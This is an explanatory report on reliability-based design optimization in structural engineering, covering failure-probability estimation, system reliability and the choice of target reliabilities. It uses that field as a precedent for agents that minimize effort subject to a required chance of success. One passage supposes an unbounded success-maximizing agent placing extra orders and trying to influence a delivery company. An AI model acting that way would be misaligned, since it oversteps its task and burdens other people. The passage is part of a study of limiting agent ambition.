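# Reliability-based design optimization in structural engineering as a precedent for success-constrained agents

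## The shared problem: least cost for a required probability of success

Reliability-based design optimization (RBDO) is a method in structural engineering for finding the cheapest or lightest design whose calculated probability of failure is below a chosen limit. Ordinary design codes apply the same idea less directly, through safety factors. Committees set these factors so that designs that follow the code have a probability of failure near a target, and the designer doesn't have to calculate it.

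Some proposals for artificial agents of limited ambition have the same form. Such an agent, which this report calls success-constrained, would consider the plans that reach a required chance of completing its task, say 95%, and choose the one with the least effort or cost. It would not try to raise that chance as high as it can. Engineers have worked on the structural version of this problem since about 1960, so there is a record of how solutions to it turn out.

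### One steel bar

A weight hanging from a steel bar produces a pulling force in the bar, called the load effect, S. The largest force the bar can bear is its resistance, R. The bar fails when S exceeds R. The designer knows neither number exactly, because the weight will vary in use, the strength of steel differs from batch to batch, and the finished bar will be slightly thicker or thinner than designed.

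A limit state is the boundary between acceptable behaviour and one defined kind of failure. Engineers write it as an equation, g = 0. For the bar, g is R − S, so the bar has strength to spare when g is positive and fails when g is negative. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group that publishes a model code for probabilistic design, distinguishes ultimate limit states, which concern the most a structure can carry, from serviceability limit states, which concern normal use, in its *Principles of limit state design*. Even one bar can have several limit states, because it might stretch too far for whatever hangs from it well before it breaks. That would need a second g with its own probability.

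The failure probability, P_f, is the calculated chance that the structure crosses a limit state within a stated period, such as a year or a working life. These numbers are usually tiny, so engineers often put them on another scale, the reliability index β. JCSS's *Reliability* gives the definition:

β = −Φ⁻¹(P_f)

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below a given value. A β of 0 means a failure probability of 50%, a β of 2 means about 2.3%, and a β of 3.8 means about 7 in 100,000. The target reliability is the β, or the equivalent P_f, that a design must meet.

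JCSS treats this probability as a degree of belief suited to decision making, and not necessarily as a frequency that anyone could observe, as with dice. Beck, Gomes and Bazán (2010), in *Sensitivity of Structural Risk Optimization with Respect to Epistemic Uncertainties*, call such figures nominal because they come from imperfect or incomplete models. A nominal 7 in 100,000 is therefore not a forecast that seven bars in every 100,000 will break. ISO's *General principles on reliability for structures* (2015) similarly notes, under its definition of a reliability target, that targets generally depend on the models and that engineers need to set them with those models in mind.

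The last term is the central safety factor, λ, which is mean resistance divided by mean load effect. A bar with λ = 1.5 is on average 50% stronger than it needs to be, but its failure probability also depends on how much the load and strength vary. If each scatters by 5% around its mean, λ = 1.5 gives a β of about 5.5. If each scatters by 30%, the same factor gives a β of about 0.9 and a failure probability of roughly 18%.

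### How much steel the target requires

Beck and colleagues work out the simplest version of this exactly. Let R and S be independent, let both follow normal distributions, and let both have the same coefficient of variation ρ (standard deviation divided by mean). Measure everything in units of the mean load effect. The spare strength R − S is then also normal, with mean λ − 1 and standard deviation ρ√(1 + λ²). Failure means that this quantity falls below zero. With ρ = 0.10, which is toward the low end of the range of 0.05 to 0.5 that they give as typical for civil engineering, the failure probability is:

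P_f = Φ((1 − λ) / (0.10 √(1 + λ²)))

If we require β = 3.8, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7.2 in 100,000, then λ − 1 = 0.38 √(1 + λ²). Squaring both sides gives a quadratic whose root above 1 is λ ≈ 1.774.

Suppose, using invented but reasonable figures, that the mean load effect is 100 kilonewtons, about the weight of ten tonnes, and the steel bears 300 newtons per square millimetre on average. The bar then needs a mean resistance of 177 kilonewtons. This requires a cross-section of about 591 square millimetres, or a round bar roughly 27 millimetres in diameter.

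| Central safety factor λ | Cross-section (mm²) | Reliability index β | Failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 333 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 417 | 1.56 | 5.9% |
| 1.50 | 500 | 2.77 | 0.28% |
| 1.77 | 591 | 3.80 | 7.2 in 100,000 |
| 2.00 | 667 | 4.47 | 4 in 1,000,000 |

Going from the fourth row to the fifth takes 13% more steel and cuts the failure probability by a factor of nearly 19. Adding more steel would keep lowering the probability, but no finite amount would bring it to zero.

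Because the scatter in strength grows in proportion to the strength, β can never exceed 1/ρ, however thick the bar. At ρ = 0.10 this limit is 10, which is too high to matter in practice, but at ρ = 0.30 it is 3.33, so no bar can meet a target of 3.8. The limit is partly an artefact of the normal distribution, which allows a small chance of negative strength. When a required probability is out of reach within a model, the problem of finding the cheapest acceptable design has no solution.

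Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, uses an example nearly identical to the bar, with a single resistance, a single load effect and a kind of central safety factor that scales the resistance. Köhler finds it surprising how well this example can represent far more complex reliability problems, at least near the best design. The bar is a reasonable model of how failure probability responds to added material, but it cannot represent a structure with several competing ways to fail.

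### The problem in symbols

Write d for the quantities that the designer chooses, X for the uncertain ones and c(d) for the cost or weight of the design. The RBDO problem is then:

minimize c(d) subject to P[g(d, X) ≤ 0] ≤ P_target

The problem is to choose the cheapest design whose probability of failure is no greater than the target. For the bar, d is the cross-section, X is the pair of load and strength, c is the price of the steel, and the answer is the row with λ = 1.77. For real structures, there is rarely a closed formula for the probability, so engineers approximate or simulate it. The target comes from outside the problem, usually from a standard or a code committee.

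*Surrogate-assisted reliability-based design optimization* (Moustapha and Sudret, 2019) gives the general version of the problem. Each identified failure mode has a probabilistic constraint with its own limit, and there are also ordinary constraints such as bounds on dimensions. No constraint covers a failure mode that nobody identified, so the search for a cheaper design can remove any protection the design happened to have against it.

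Moustapha and Sudret trace this formulation to Hilton and Feigen's 1960 paper "Minimum Weight Analysis Based on Structural Reliability" in the *Journal of the Aerospace Sciences*. Kalaba's "Design of minimal weight structures for given reliability and cost" (1961) improved the computing procedure and extended the problem from weight to the cost of materials. Practical solution methods flourished only in the 1980s, which Moustapha and Sudret attribute partly to the difficulty of calculating the probability.

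Researchers still use this form. *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory* (2026) applies it to algorithms that decide where to place material within a region. In one example, the algorithm produced two designs with similar amounts of material, one with a limit on failure probability and one without. The design with the limit had more bars inside the region. A check with 200,000 simulated cases estimated its failure probability at 0.0012, compared with 0.0158 for the other design.

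### Two neighbouring problems

RBDO is easy to confuse with two other problems that also involve cost and failure probability. One is to minimize expected total cost, which is the cost of building plus the cost of failure multiplied by its probability. The designer needs no target failure probability, because minimizing the total determines the best one. Moustapha and Sudret report that early work took this approach, but that the difficulty of pricing a structural failure kept it out of engineering practice. Pricing failure is still difficult. Beck and Verzenhassi (2008), in *Risk optimization of a steel frame communications tower subject to tornado winds*, price deaths and injuries by the compensation due, and they admit that this makes the calculation possible without really resolving the difficulty. Where lives or the environment are at stake, they also allow a hybrid that minimizes expected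 total cost under a cap on the failure probability.

The two approaches can give very different designs for the bar. In the cost model of Beck and colleagues, building costs are proportional to λ and a failure costs k times as much as building. With k = 20, the upper end of the range they study, the bar with the lowest total cost has λ of about 1.50 and a failure probability near 0.27%. Minimizing total cost gives λ = 1.77 only if k rises to about 600. A value that high can be reasonable because a failing bar can bring down much more than itself. A target of 3.8 therefore sets a cost of failure implicitly. Köhler similarly describes a reliability requirement as a simplified decision rule that stands in for a full weighing of consequences.

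The simplification causes problems when some failures are more serious than others. In *On the Effects of Uncertainty and Risk on Structural Design Optimization*, Beck and Gomes first found the designs with the lowest expected total cost, then ran RBDO with the failure probability of those designs as the limit. When different failure modes had different costs, the RBDO designs were cheaper to make and just as unlikely to fail, but their expected total cost was higher. A single limit on the probability that anything fails treats all failures alike, so an optimizer can make a design cheaper to build by allowing more of the costly failures and fewer of the cheap ones.

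The other neighbouring problem is to maximize reliability within a budget. *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke, 2026) describes this as turning the constraint into the objective, and traces the linear version to Charnes and Cooper (1963). It makes sense where failures must be extremely rare. For example, a memory chip contains millions of cells, so the highest acceptable failure rate for each cell is between about one in a hundred million and one in a million.

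If both methods size the same bar with a budget large enough for λ = 2.00, the reliability-maximizer uses all 667 square millimetres of steel that the budget allows. If the budget doubles, it uses twice as much steel. RBDO uses 591 square millimetres in both cases and leaves the rest of the budget unspent.

### The agent beside the bar

That difference makes the form attractive for agents. An agent that aims only to make success as likely as possible is like the reliability-maximizer, but often has no firm budget. Suppose its task is to get a replacement part delivered by Friday. One order will probably be enough. A second order from another supplier raises the chance a little, a third raises it a little more, and after that the agent could try to influence the delivery company. Because each step helps, the agent has no reason under this objective to stop.

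A success-constrained agent, like a structural designer working to a reliability target, can stop once it reaches the required probability of success. If one order already gives a 96% chance and the requirement is 95%, a second order only adds cost.

| Structural design | Success-constrained agent |
| --- | --- |
| Design variables, such as a bar's cross-section | Plans open to the agent |
| Cost or weight | Effort, money or other resources |
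| Uncertain loads and strengths | Whatever the agent cannot predict about its task |
| Failure: the structure crosses a limit state | Task failure |
| Target failure probability | One minus the required probability of success |

The hope is that the agent stops working once it meets its target and never chooses drastic plans, which presumably also cost more. How closely an agent's situation matches a structural bar's is debatable, but the two problems have the same mathematical form, which is enough to make the engineering record relevant to three questions.

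Structural design raises three questions for agents that minimize effort subject to a required probability of success. The first is where the cheapest acceptable designs end up. If they sit exactly on the limit, an agent that chooses the same way will have no margin when its estimate is slightly off. The second is what happens when a structure can fail in a way that the calculation omits. An agent's definition of task failure will also have gaps, and minimizing effort may lead it to choose plans that fail in ways the definition misses. The third is why engineers, who can calculate a failure probability and design to it, still keep safety factors and spare load paths that are unnecessary according to the calculation.

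## Estimating the probability of failure

Few structures are as simple as the steel bar, so engineers usually have to calculate the failure probability in steps. JCSS's *Annex C* lists the steps for one part of a structure and one failure mode: choose the limit state equation, set the period that the probability covers, give each uncertain quantity a distribution, calculate the probability, and check how sensitive the result is to the inputs. JCSS considers choosing the distributions perhaps the most important step, because they have a major effect on the result.

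### From a list of failure modes to an integral

The engineer first lists the ways the structure could fail, which for the bar would include pulling out of its connection, and writes a limit state equation for each. The calculated probability covers only the failure modes on this list.

The next step is to choose a distribution for each variable. JCSS suggests a lognormal distribution for many material strengths, because it rules out negative values, and a normal or lognormal one for dimensions. For a load that varies over time, engineers usually model the largest value in the period. If the bar has to last 50 years, S is the heaviest load in those 50 years. Engineers often describe such maxima with the Gumbel distribution, which has a heavier upper tail than the normal. Two independent loads, such as wind and snow, will rarely peak at the same moment, so adding their maxima would greatly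 overstate the danger. Engineers often simplify the problem by combining the maximum of one load with an ordinary value of the other, then swapping the two and taking the worse case.

Engineers seldom choose these distributions from scratch. The JCSS model code supplies them for common loads and materials, as does *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on Europe's structural design standards.

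The formula for strength is also uncertain. Even if an engineer knew a part's exact dimensions and steel quality, the predicted strength would differ somewhat from the measured one. Engineers therefore include a model-error variable, θ, which is the actual value divided by the predicted value. JCSS's *Model Uncertainties* explains how to estimate θ by testing a representative set of specimens, measuring all the inputs, and seeing how the ratio varies. It adds that good sets of tests are often unavailable, in which case the figures for θ rest purely on engineering judgement.

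This variable can greatly affect the failure probability. Suppose the strength formula for the bar is right on average, but θ has a coefficient of variation of 0.05. If we treat the product of θ and R as normal, β drops from 3.80 to about 3.48 and the failure probability rises from 7.2 to 25 in 100,000. If the formula also underestimates strength by 10% on average, β is about 3.96 instead. JCSS notes that formulas in design codes often do underestimate strength. The calculations below omit θ unless otherwise noted.

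With all this in place, the failure probability for one mode is an integral:

P_f = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over all x where g(x) ≤ 0

Here x is a set of values for all the uncertain quantities and f is their joint probability density. For the bar, the graph of f is a surface above a plane whose axes are load and strength. The total volume under the surface is 1, and the failure probability is the volume over the region where load exceeds strength.

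A computer can add up this volume directly when there are only two variables. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) puts the limit of direct integration at about seven to ten variables, even when g is a one-line formula. In practice, calculating g for a single set of values may require a full simulation of the structure. Most methods in this field reduce the number of these evaluations.

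### The first-order reliability method

The most popular shortcut is the first-order reliability method (FORM). It relies on the idea that most of the failure probability usually lies close to a single point, the most probable combination of values at which the structure fails.

The engineer first puts all the variables on a common scale, on which each is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the bar, with forces in kilonewtons, this means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation:

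u_S = (S − 100) / 10 and u_R = (R − 177.4) / 17.74

A variable that is not normally distributed needs a nonlinear conversion that preserves probabilities, so a load with a 1% chance of being exceeded becomes the value of u with the same chance of being exceeded.

On the new scale, the probability density is highest at the origin, where every variable has its mean value, and falls off equally fast in all directions. The most probable failure point is therefore the point on the failure boundary closest to the origin. The bar's boundary, R = S, becomes the straight line 177.4 + 17.74 u_R = 100 + 10 u_S, and its closest point is at u_R = −3.31 and u_S = 1.87. The distance from the origin to this point is β = √(3.31² + 1.87²) = 3.80.

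Finally, the engineer replaces the true boundary with a straight one that touches it at this point. The probability of falling beyond a straight boundary at distance β is Φ(−β), which here is 7.2 in 100,000. The bar's boundary was already straight, so FORM gives the exact answer.

Converted back to forces, the load and strength in a typical failure of this bar are both about 119 kilonewtons. That load is 19% above its mean, which is not very unusual, but the strength is about 33% below its mean, which is very unusual. Strength accounts for about three quarters of the variance in R − S because both quantities have a 10% scatter and the mean strength is 177 kilonewtons, compared with 100 for the load. Halving the scatter in strength would raise β to about 5.8, while halving the scatter in load would raise it only to 4.2.

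The balance is different when loads are harder to predict. In a teaching example from *Structural Safety Criteria* (Köhler, 2025), the load has a coefficient of variation of 0.34 and the strength 0.10. Reaching a β of 3.8 requires a central safety factor of about 2.6, and the load at the most probable failure point is about twice its mean.

When the boundary is curved, a search algorithm has to find the closest point step by step. According to Vrouwenvelder, each step takes n + 1 evaluations of g for n variables: one at the current point and one per variable to find the slope. A problem with 20 variables that takes ten steps would need about 210 evaluations, which is very few by the standards of this field.

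### Where the first-order method goes wrong

Vrouwenvelder lists three problems. The search may never converge, it may converge on a point that is only locally the closest, or it may find the right point on a boundary too curved for a straight one to approximate well. An engineer will notice the first problem but may miss the other two.

An artificial case shows how large the error from curvature can be. Suppose there are two variables and failure occurs everywhere outside a circle of radius 3.8 around the origin. FORM still gives 7.2 in 100,000, because the closest point is still 3.8 away, but the true probability is about 73 in 100,000. With ten variables and a sphere of the same radius, it is about 15%. Real boundaries don't wrap around the origin like this, but distance alone is a poor guide to the probability of failure when there are many variables and strong curvature. The second-order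 method, SORM, corrects for the boundary's curvature at the most probable failure point, but not elsewhere.

FORM can also be wrong when there are several separate failure regions. If a bar can fail by stretching under a downward pull or by buckling under an upward push, its two failure boundaries lie on different sides of the origin. When both are 3.8 from the origin, the failure probability is about twice what FORM gives for either one, and a search for the nearest failure point that starts near one boundary may never reach the other. JCSS finds FORM and SORM adequate for a wide range of problems, but warns that error estimates exist only in a few special cases. It suggests checking the results by simulation, particularly when an engineer suspects more than one such point.

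### Simulation and surrogate models

Monte Carlo simulation makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. The computer draws random values for all the variables, checks whether g is negative, repeats this N times and reports the share of runs that failed. The number of variables hardly matters. The difficulty is that failures are rare, because the relative standard error of the estimate is about:

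1 / √(N P_f)

For an error of 10%, the simulation has to produce about 100 failures. At a failure probability of 7.2 in 100,000, this takes about 1.4 million runs. If each run takes a minute, a single processor would take more than two and a half years. The 200,000 runs used to check the topology designs in the previous section were enough because those designs failed about once in a thousand cases or more often. For the bar, 200,000 runs would produce only about 14 failures and an error of about 26%.

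One remedy is importance sampling, which draws most samples near the most probable failure point and weights each one to correct for the bias. For the bar, about 430 samples centred on that point with their usual scatter give the same 10% error as 1.4 million ordinary ones. However, the method requires knowing where that point is, and samples centred on one failure region will mostly miss a second one elsewhere.

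Subset simulation needs less prior knowledge. It breaks a rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. The bar has 77 kilonewtons of spare strength on average. In about one case in ten, it has less than 51. Among those cases, about one in ten has less than 30, and the next two thresholds, chosen in the same way, are about 14 and 1.7. Of the cases below 1.7, about 72% have no spare strength at all and fail. The failure probability is the product:

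0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.72 = 7.2 in 100,000

At each stage the computer makes small random changes to the cases that fell below the last threshold and keeps only the results that stay below it. Five stages of 4,000 runs each would bring the error to about 10% if the runs were independent. Because the new cases resemble the old ones, reaching that error takes somewhat more runs, but still a small fraction of 1.4 million.

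Another way to save time is to replace most runs of the full structural simulation with a surrogate model, a fast approximation that engineers fit to a limited number of full runs and then use for the Monte Carlo sampling. Moustapha and Sudret build theirs adaptively, adding full runs where they will most improve the surrogate. One type they use is Kriging, which interpolates between known results and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, so the algorithm can search for points where the surrogate does not clearly predict whether the structure fails. Vrouwenvelder cites a thesis by Waarts (2000) in which a combination of surrogate modelling and sampling in random directions needed as few as seven full evaluations per variable. These savings matter most when an optimizer needs a new estimate for every design it considers. However, the surrogate introduces its own error, and more sampling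 from it will not reveal a failure region that none of the full runs came near.

### Why a limit on each part does not limit the whole

So far the calculation has covered one part and one failure mode. JCSS describes two basic ways to combine several parts or modes. A series system, such as a chain, fails if any of its parts fails. A parallel system, such as a group of cables holding up the same load, fails only when all of its parts have failed.

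If ten of our bars hang end to end, each with a failure probability of 7.2 in 100,000, the probability that at least one fails lies between the largest individual probability and the sum of all ten, or between 7.2 and 72 in 100,000. It would be at the lower end if all ten bars always failed together. They share a load, but most of the uncertainty is in their separate strengths, so the probability is within about 1% of the sum. Each bar meets the target β of 3.8, but the chain has a β of about 3.2. To bring the chain to 3.8, each bar would need a β of about 4.3 and 10% more steel.

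This matters for Moustapha and Sudret's formulation of the RBDO problem, which sets a separate probability limit for each failure mode. A design can meet every limit and still have an overall probability of failure several times higher than any of them allows. Ordinary design has the same problem because, according to JCSS, it mostly deals with individual components.

Parallel systems can be much safer than their parts, but this depends on what a part does after it fails. Suppose we replace the bar with two bars of half the cross-section, side by side, with independent strengths. If the steel is ductile, an overloaded bar stretches but keeps carrying its share, so the strengths add up. A weak bar is often paired with a stronger one, so the failure probability falls to about 0.07 in 100,000, roughly a hundredth of the single bar's, with no extra steel. If the bars are brittle, the first one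 to snap transfers its whole load to the other, which is almost never strong enough to hold it. The pair then fails about as soon as the weaker bar does, with a probability of about 14 in 100,000, twice that of the single bar and about 200 times that of the ductile pair.

*Structural System Reliability* (2021), a review of methods for such problems, lists this redistribution of load among the main difficulties, along with statistical dependence between failures. Dependence is especially damaging to parallel systems because a second component protects against weakness in the first, but not against an error that affects both. If the strength formula for the two ductile bars has the 5% model error from earlier, and the error is the same for both, their failure probability rises about 17-fold, to 1.2 in 100,000, compared with about 3.5-fold for the single bar.

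For large systems, engineers often settle for bounds on the probability of failure. The simple bounds used for the chain require only each part's probability of failure, but the upper and lower bounds can be far apart. Ditlevsen published narrower bounds in 1979 that also use the probability that each pair of parts fails together.

### How much depends on the tails

Failures come from values in the tails of the distributions, where there is little or no data. The cases in the table use the same bar, with λ = 1.77, and differ only in their assumptions.

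| Assumptions about load and strength | Coefficient of variation of each | β | Failures per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both normal | 0.10 | 3.80 | 7.2 |
| Both lognormal | 0.10 | 4.06 | 2.4 |
| Strength lognormal, load Gumbel | 0.10 | 3.50 | 23 |
| Both normal | 0.12 | 3.17 | 77 |

The first three rows have identical means and standard deviations. Switching from normal to lognormal distributions cuts the failure probability to a third, mainly because very weak bars become rarer. Giving the load a Gumbel distribution then makes failure almost ten times as likely.

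More tests would be of limited help. According to JCSS's *Annex D*, which discusses how to interpret these probabilities, determining the type of distribution takes an unrealistic amount of data, even though the results can be very sensitive to it. If several distributions fit equally well, JCSS recommends choosing the one that gives the lowest reliability.

The last row keeps the normal distributions and raises both coefficients of variation from 0.10 to 0.12, which makes failure about 11 times as likely. An error of this size is easy to make, because a standard deviation estimated from about a dozen test pieces has a standard error of about 20%. Restoring β to 3.8 would take a bar with a cross-section only about 15% larger, so a fairly small safety margin can cover a large error in the calculated probability.

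### What the number means

Engineers still debate what a failure probability describes, after more than 50 years of using the concept (Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*). Many people still read it as a frequency that anyone could observe in a large group of similar bars, which would make it a property of the structure, like its weight.

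Köhler argues that reliability and failure probability are attributes only of the analysis, and that people who treat a target reliability as a fixed requirement mistake them for properties that a structure can display. Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005), in *Structural Reliability Methods*, take a similar but slightly milder position, that these values measure the overall quality of the engineer's knowledge about the structure and not just a physical property.

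Their best argument is that the estimated probability of failure can change when only our knowledge of the structure changes. It can even fall when we learn that the structure is probably weaker than we thought. Suppose tests on the steel in our bar show that its mean strength is 5% lower than assumed, but its coefficient of variation is 0.05 rather than 0.10. The bar has not changed, yet β rises from 3.80 to about 5.2 because a very low strength is now much less plausible.

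JCSS considers three interpretations of failure probability. It rejects the frequency interpretation for structural design because the data are nearly always too scarce, though it accepts the conditional statement that a structure has a certain failure probability given a set of statistical models. A purely formal interpretation treats the numbers as steps in a design procedure, which is good if it produces, on average, designs similar to those of its successful predecessors. A code that assumed more scatter and permitted a correspondingly higher failure probability would then be equally valid. JCSS sees advantages in this interpretation, but if the numbers mean nothing, engineers cannot properly update them with new measurements or use them to weigh costs against risks.

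For this reason JCSS treats the numbers as Bayesian degrees of belief. It claims only that such probabilities will be correct on average over many decisions, provided the judgements behind them are not biased towards optimism or pessimism. When data are plentiful, the Bayesian and frequency interpretations converge. The model code's figures are also nominal in that they leave out gross errors, such as serious mistakes in design or construction. JCSS names these errors as one of the main reasons calculated probabilities differ from real failure rates.

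The table of tail assumptions supports Köhler and Ditlevsen on the main point. A large population of similar bars would have one real failure rate, but the four sets of assumptions give rates of 2.4, 7.2, 23 and 77 per 100,000, and an engineer with ordinary data could defend more than one of them. Comparisons between designs depend less on the assumptions. For example, a thicker bar of the same steel is safer than a thinner one under all four sets.

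Ditlevsen and Madsen conclude that engineers should compare failure probabilities only when they come from the same model. Different models that fit the same information can give different probabilities, and the disagreement grows as failures become rarer. They liken this to strength tests on materials, whose results are comparable only if the laboratories use the same test method. The same applies to comparing a design with a target. Our bar passes a target of 3.8 if both quantities are lognormal and fails it if the load is Gumbel, so an engineer who is free to choose the distributions can largely determine whether a design passes. JCSS therefore standardizes the distribution types engineers should use.

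## Choosing the target probability

Even if every engineer used the same distributions, someone would still have to decide how small the failure probability should be. Köhler describes the three levels of decision making in ISO 2394, the standard on structural reliability. They differ in how much the engineer works out and how much a committee has settled in advance.

In risk-informed decision making, the engineer compares the possible consequences of each option and looks for the one with the highest expected utility. For the steel bar, the options would include yearly inspections and a thicker bar. This method takes a lot of expertise, so engineers mostly keep it for exceptional structures. Reliability-based design, which includes RBDO, replaces the comparison of consequences with a target β. In semi-probabilistic design, the engineer follows an ordinary code, which supplies a fairly high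 load and a fairly low strength, plus partial factors that raise the load and lower the strength further. The bar passes if its reduced strength exceeds the increased load. Engineers design most structures this way.

*Target Reliability II* (Köhler, 2025) describes setting a fixed target, instead of making a risk-informed decision, as a game between a code writer and chance. The code writer picks a β, chance determines the structure, a designer sizes it to meet that β exactly, and chance then determines the actual loads and strengths. Because the code writer has to choose before knowing the structure, the target gives the best design only if it happens to suit that structure. Anyone who requires a 95% success rate from an agent has the same problem if they choose the figure before knowing how bad failure at a particular task would be.

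### The cost-optimal target

To find the best target for a class of structures, Köhler uses a cost model that Rüdiger Rackwitz published in 2002. It assumes that the owner rebuilds the structure whenever it fails or becomes obsolete, and follows the same design rule each time. The expected cost of all this, in today's money, is:

E[C] = (C₀ + C_I p) + (C₀ + C_I p + H) P(p)/γ + (C₀ + C_I p + D) ω/γ

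Here p is the strength the designer chooses, C₀ is the part of the construction cost that doesn't depend on strength, and C_I is the price of one more unit of strength. P(p) is the yearly failure probability, H is the cost of a failure apart from rebuilding, D is the cost of demolition, ω is the yearly rate at which structures become obsolete, and γ is the interest rate. Dividing by γ turns a yearly cost into a lump sum. At 3% interest, for example, a dollar a year forever is worth about $33 today.

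The cheapest design is where the derivative with respect to p is zero. P is tiny compared with γ + ω, and C_I p is usually small compared with C₀, so the condition simplifies to:

C_I (γ + ω) = (C₀ + H) × (−dP/dp)

The left side is the yearly cost of another unit of strength, including its share of future replacements. The right side is the yearly drop in expected failure cost from that unit. While the right side is larger, adding strength saves more than it costs, and the designer should stop adding it when the two sides are equal. Only the slope of P appears in the condition, so leaving out failures that extra strength cannot prevent doesn't change the optimum.

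Suppose our bar supports a structure that costs $1 million to build. S is now the heaviest load in one year, again with a mean of 100 kilonewtons and a scatter of 10%, and p is the central safety factor λ. Raising λ by 1 costs $10,000, or 1% of the construction cost. A failure costs $3 million on top of the $1 million for rebuilding. Interest is 3% and obsolescence 2%, which means a replacement about every 50 years. An extra unit of λ then costs $500 a year, so the slope at the optimum has to be:

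−dP/dλ = 500 / 4,000,000 = 0.000125

With the formula for the bar's failure probability, this happens at λ ≈ 1.93, where the yearly β is about 4.3 and the yearly failure probability is about 1 in 100,000. At λ = 1.77, raising λ by 0.01 costs $5 a year and reduces expected failure costs by about $38. At λ = 2.00, the same increase still costs $5 but saves only about $2.

Making the bar too strong costs less than making it too weak by about the same amount. A bar with λ = 2.09 costs about $47 a year more than the best one, once we count the failures it prevents, while a bar with λ = 1.77, about as far off on the weak side, costs about $174 more.

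The assumed price of strength is a little low but has the right order of magnitude. *Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22* (Maguire, Bean and colleagues, 2022) describes new snow loads in ASCE 7, the main American standard for design loads. In Baltimore, the change raised the total design load on a roof by 30% but raised the total cost of two sample metal buildings by less than 1%. At that rate, raising λ by 1 would add about 1.5% to the construction cost, and the optimal β would be about 4.2.

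### How far the target moves

The optimum shifts when the assumptions change. In each row below, one thing differs from the worked case.

| Change | λ | Yearly β | Yearly failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.93 | 4.27 | 1.0 in 100,000 |
| Failure costs 8 times construction, not 3 | 1.99 | 4.44 | 0.44 in 100,000 |
| Extra strength costs ten times as much | 1.75 | 3.73 | 9.4 in 100,000 |
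| Structure lasts 5 years, not 50 | 1.81 | 3.92 | 4.4 in 100,000 |
| Scatter of 15% in strength and 30% in load, both lognormal | 3.6 | 3.98 | 3.5 in 100,000 |

In the first three rows, the optimal failure probability is roughly proportional to the price of strength and inversely proportional to the total loss from a failure. Making strength ten times as expensive raises the optimal probability nearly tenfold. A designer therefore can't tell whether 1 in 100,000 is an acceptable probability without knowing how much a failure would cost and how much it would cost to prevent.

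A short-lived structure has less time to recoup spending on safety. Vrouwenvelder notes that the optimal yearly failure probability is higher for short lives, while the optimal failure probability over the whole life stays about the same. In the last row, the larger scatter makes reliability expensive. The best bar needs nearly twice as much steel as in the worked case and still has a lower β.

### When lives are at stake

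The optimum minimizes expected cost, which may not protect people well enough. Köhler therefore adds a separate limit, the marginal life-saving cost principle. It requires the designer to keep adding strength as long as each life saved costs less than a set amount, W, which represents what society is willing to pay. If a failure kills N people on average, the least acceptable design satisfies:

C_I (γ + ω) = W N × (−dP/dp)

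This is the same condition as for the economic optimum, with W N in place of the money lost in a failure, so the life-safety limit is stricter whenever W N is larger than that loss. Köhler takes W from ISO 2394, which lists about $2.8 million for the United States at 3% interest, alongside income data for 2008. In the worked case, where a failure costs $4 million, the life-safety limit is stricter than the economic optimum once a failure would kill more than about 1.4 people on average. It requires a β of about 4.2 with one expected death, slightly below the economic optimum, and about 4.5 with five.

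One way to set W is the Life Quality Index, which Nathwani, Pandey and Lind proposed in 1997. It combines income per person, g, and life expectancy, e, usually in the form:

L = g^q × e

The exponent q reflects how people trade income against free time. A safety measure passes if it doesn't lower L. For small changes, this means the percentage loss of income is at most 1/q times the percentage gain in life expectancy. If q is 0.2, a 1% gain in life expectancy justifies giving up at most 5% of income.

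This method assumes that national averages show how people want to trade money against risk, and that only the expected number of deaths matters. It therefore treats one collapse that kills a hundred people the same as a hundred collapses that each kill one. However, Europe's basic design standard, EN 1990, lists public aversion to failure as a reason to choose higher reliability. W comes from small changes in the risk of death and describes what a society can afford to spend on reducing that risk. Köhler stresses that it is not the value of a person's life.

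Van Coile and Pandey report considerable support for the Life Quality Index among researchers. The more serious objection is that the index gives people in poor countries less protection. For Mali, W is about $48,000 at the same interest rate. With the same costs and one expected death, the least acceptable β would be about 3.2 instead of 4.2, so the permitted failure probability would be nearly 60 times as high. A supporter could reply that a poor country can save more lives by spending the money on something else, such as clinics. This is a good reason not to require American levels of safety spending in Mali, but people in the building benefit only if someone actually spends the money that way.

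JCSS also finds the optimal reliability controversial when the expected loss of life is important, and Vrouwenvelder allows that there may be ethical or legal reasons for a fixed yearly limit on the risk to people. According to *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts* (de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars, 2023), the Dutch standard for existing structures, NEN 8700, limits any individual's yearly risk of death to 1 in 100,000. For structures with medium consequences of failure, this leads to a minimum yearly β of 3.4, or a failure probability of about 34 in 100,000. These figures imply that a person exposed to such a failure has about a 3% chance of dying. The limit is the same whatever extra strength costs, so it can permit a risk that would be very cheap to reduce. NEN 8700 partly corrects this by requiring a higher β in some cases for economic reasons.

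### The targets in force

JCSS's *Target Reliability* gives a table of yearly targets based on cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures. ISO 2394 contains the same table, according to Köhler. ISO confirmed the standard's 2015 edition in 2020 and began another periodic review in July 2025.

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
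| Large | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Normal | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Small | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

These values run from a yearly failure probability of about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a million. JCSS considers 4.2 the most common case. It sorts structures by the ratio of total cost (construction plus failure) to construction cost. A ratio below 2 counts as minor (silos and masts), 2 to 5 as moderate (offices and apartments), and 5 to 10 as large (hospitals and main bridges). If the ratio is above 10 and the absolute loss is also large, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built. Our worked case has a ratio of 4, so its optimum of 4.3 is close to the tabulated 4.2.

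JCSS also recommends a higher target reliability for parts that would collapse without warning, and a lower one where the scatter in load or strength exceeds 40%, because high reliability would then be prohibitively expensive. For permanent failures that only make a structure less usable, the yearly targets are between 1.3 and 2.3.

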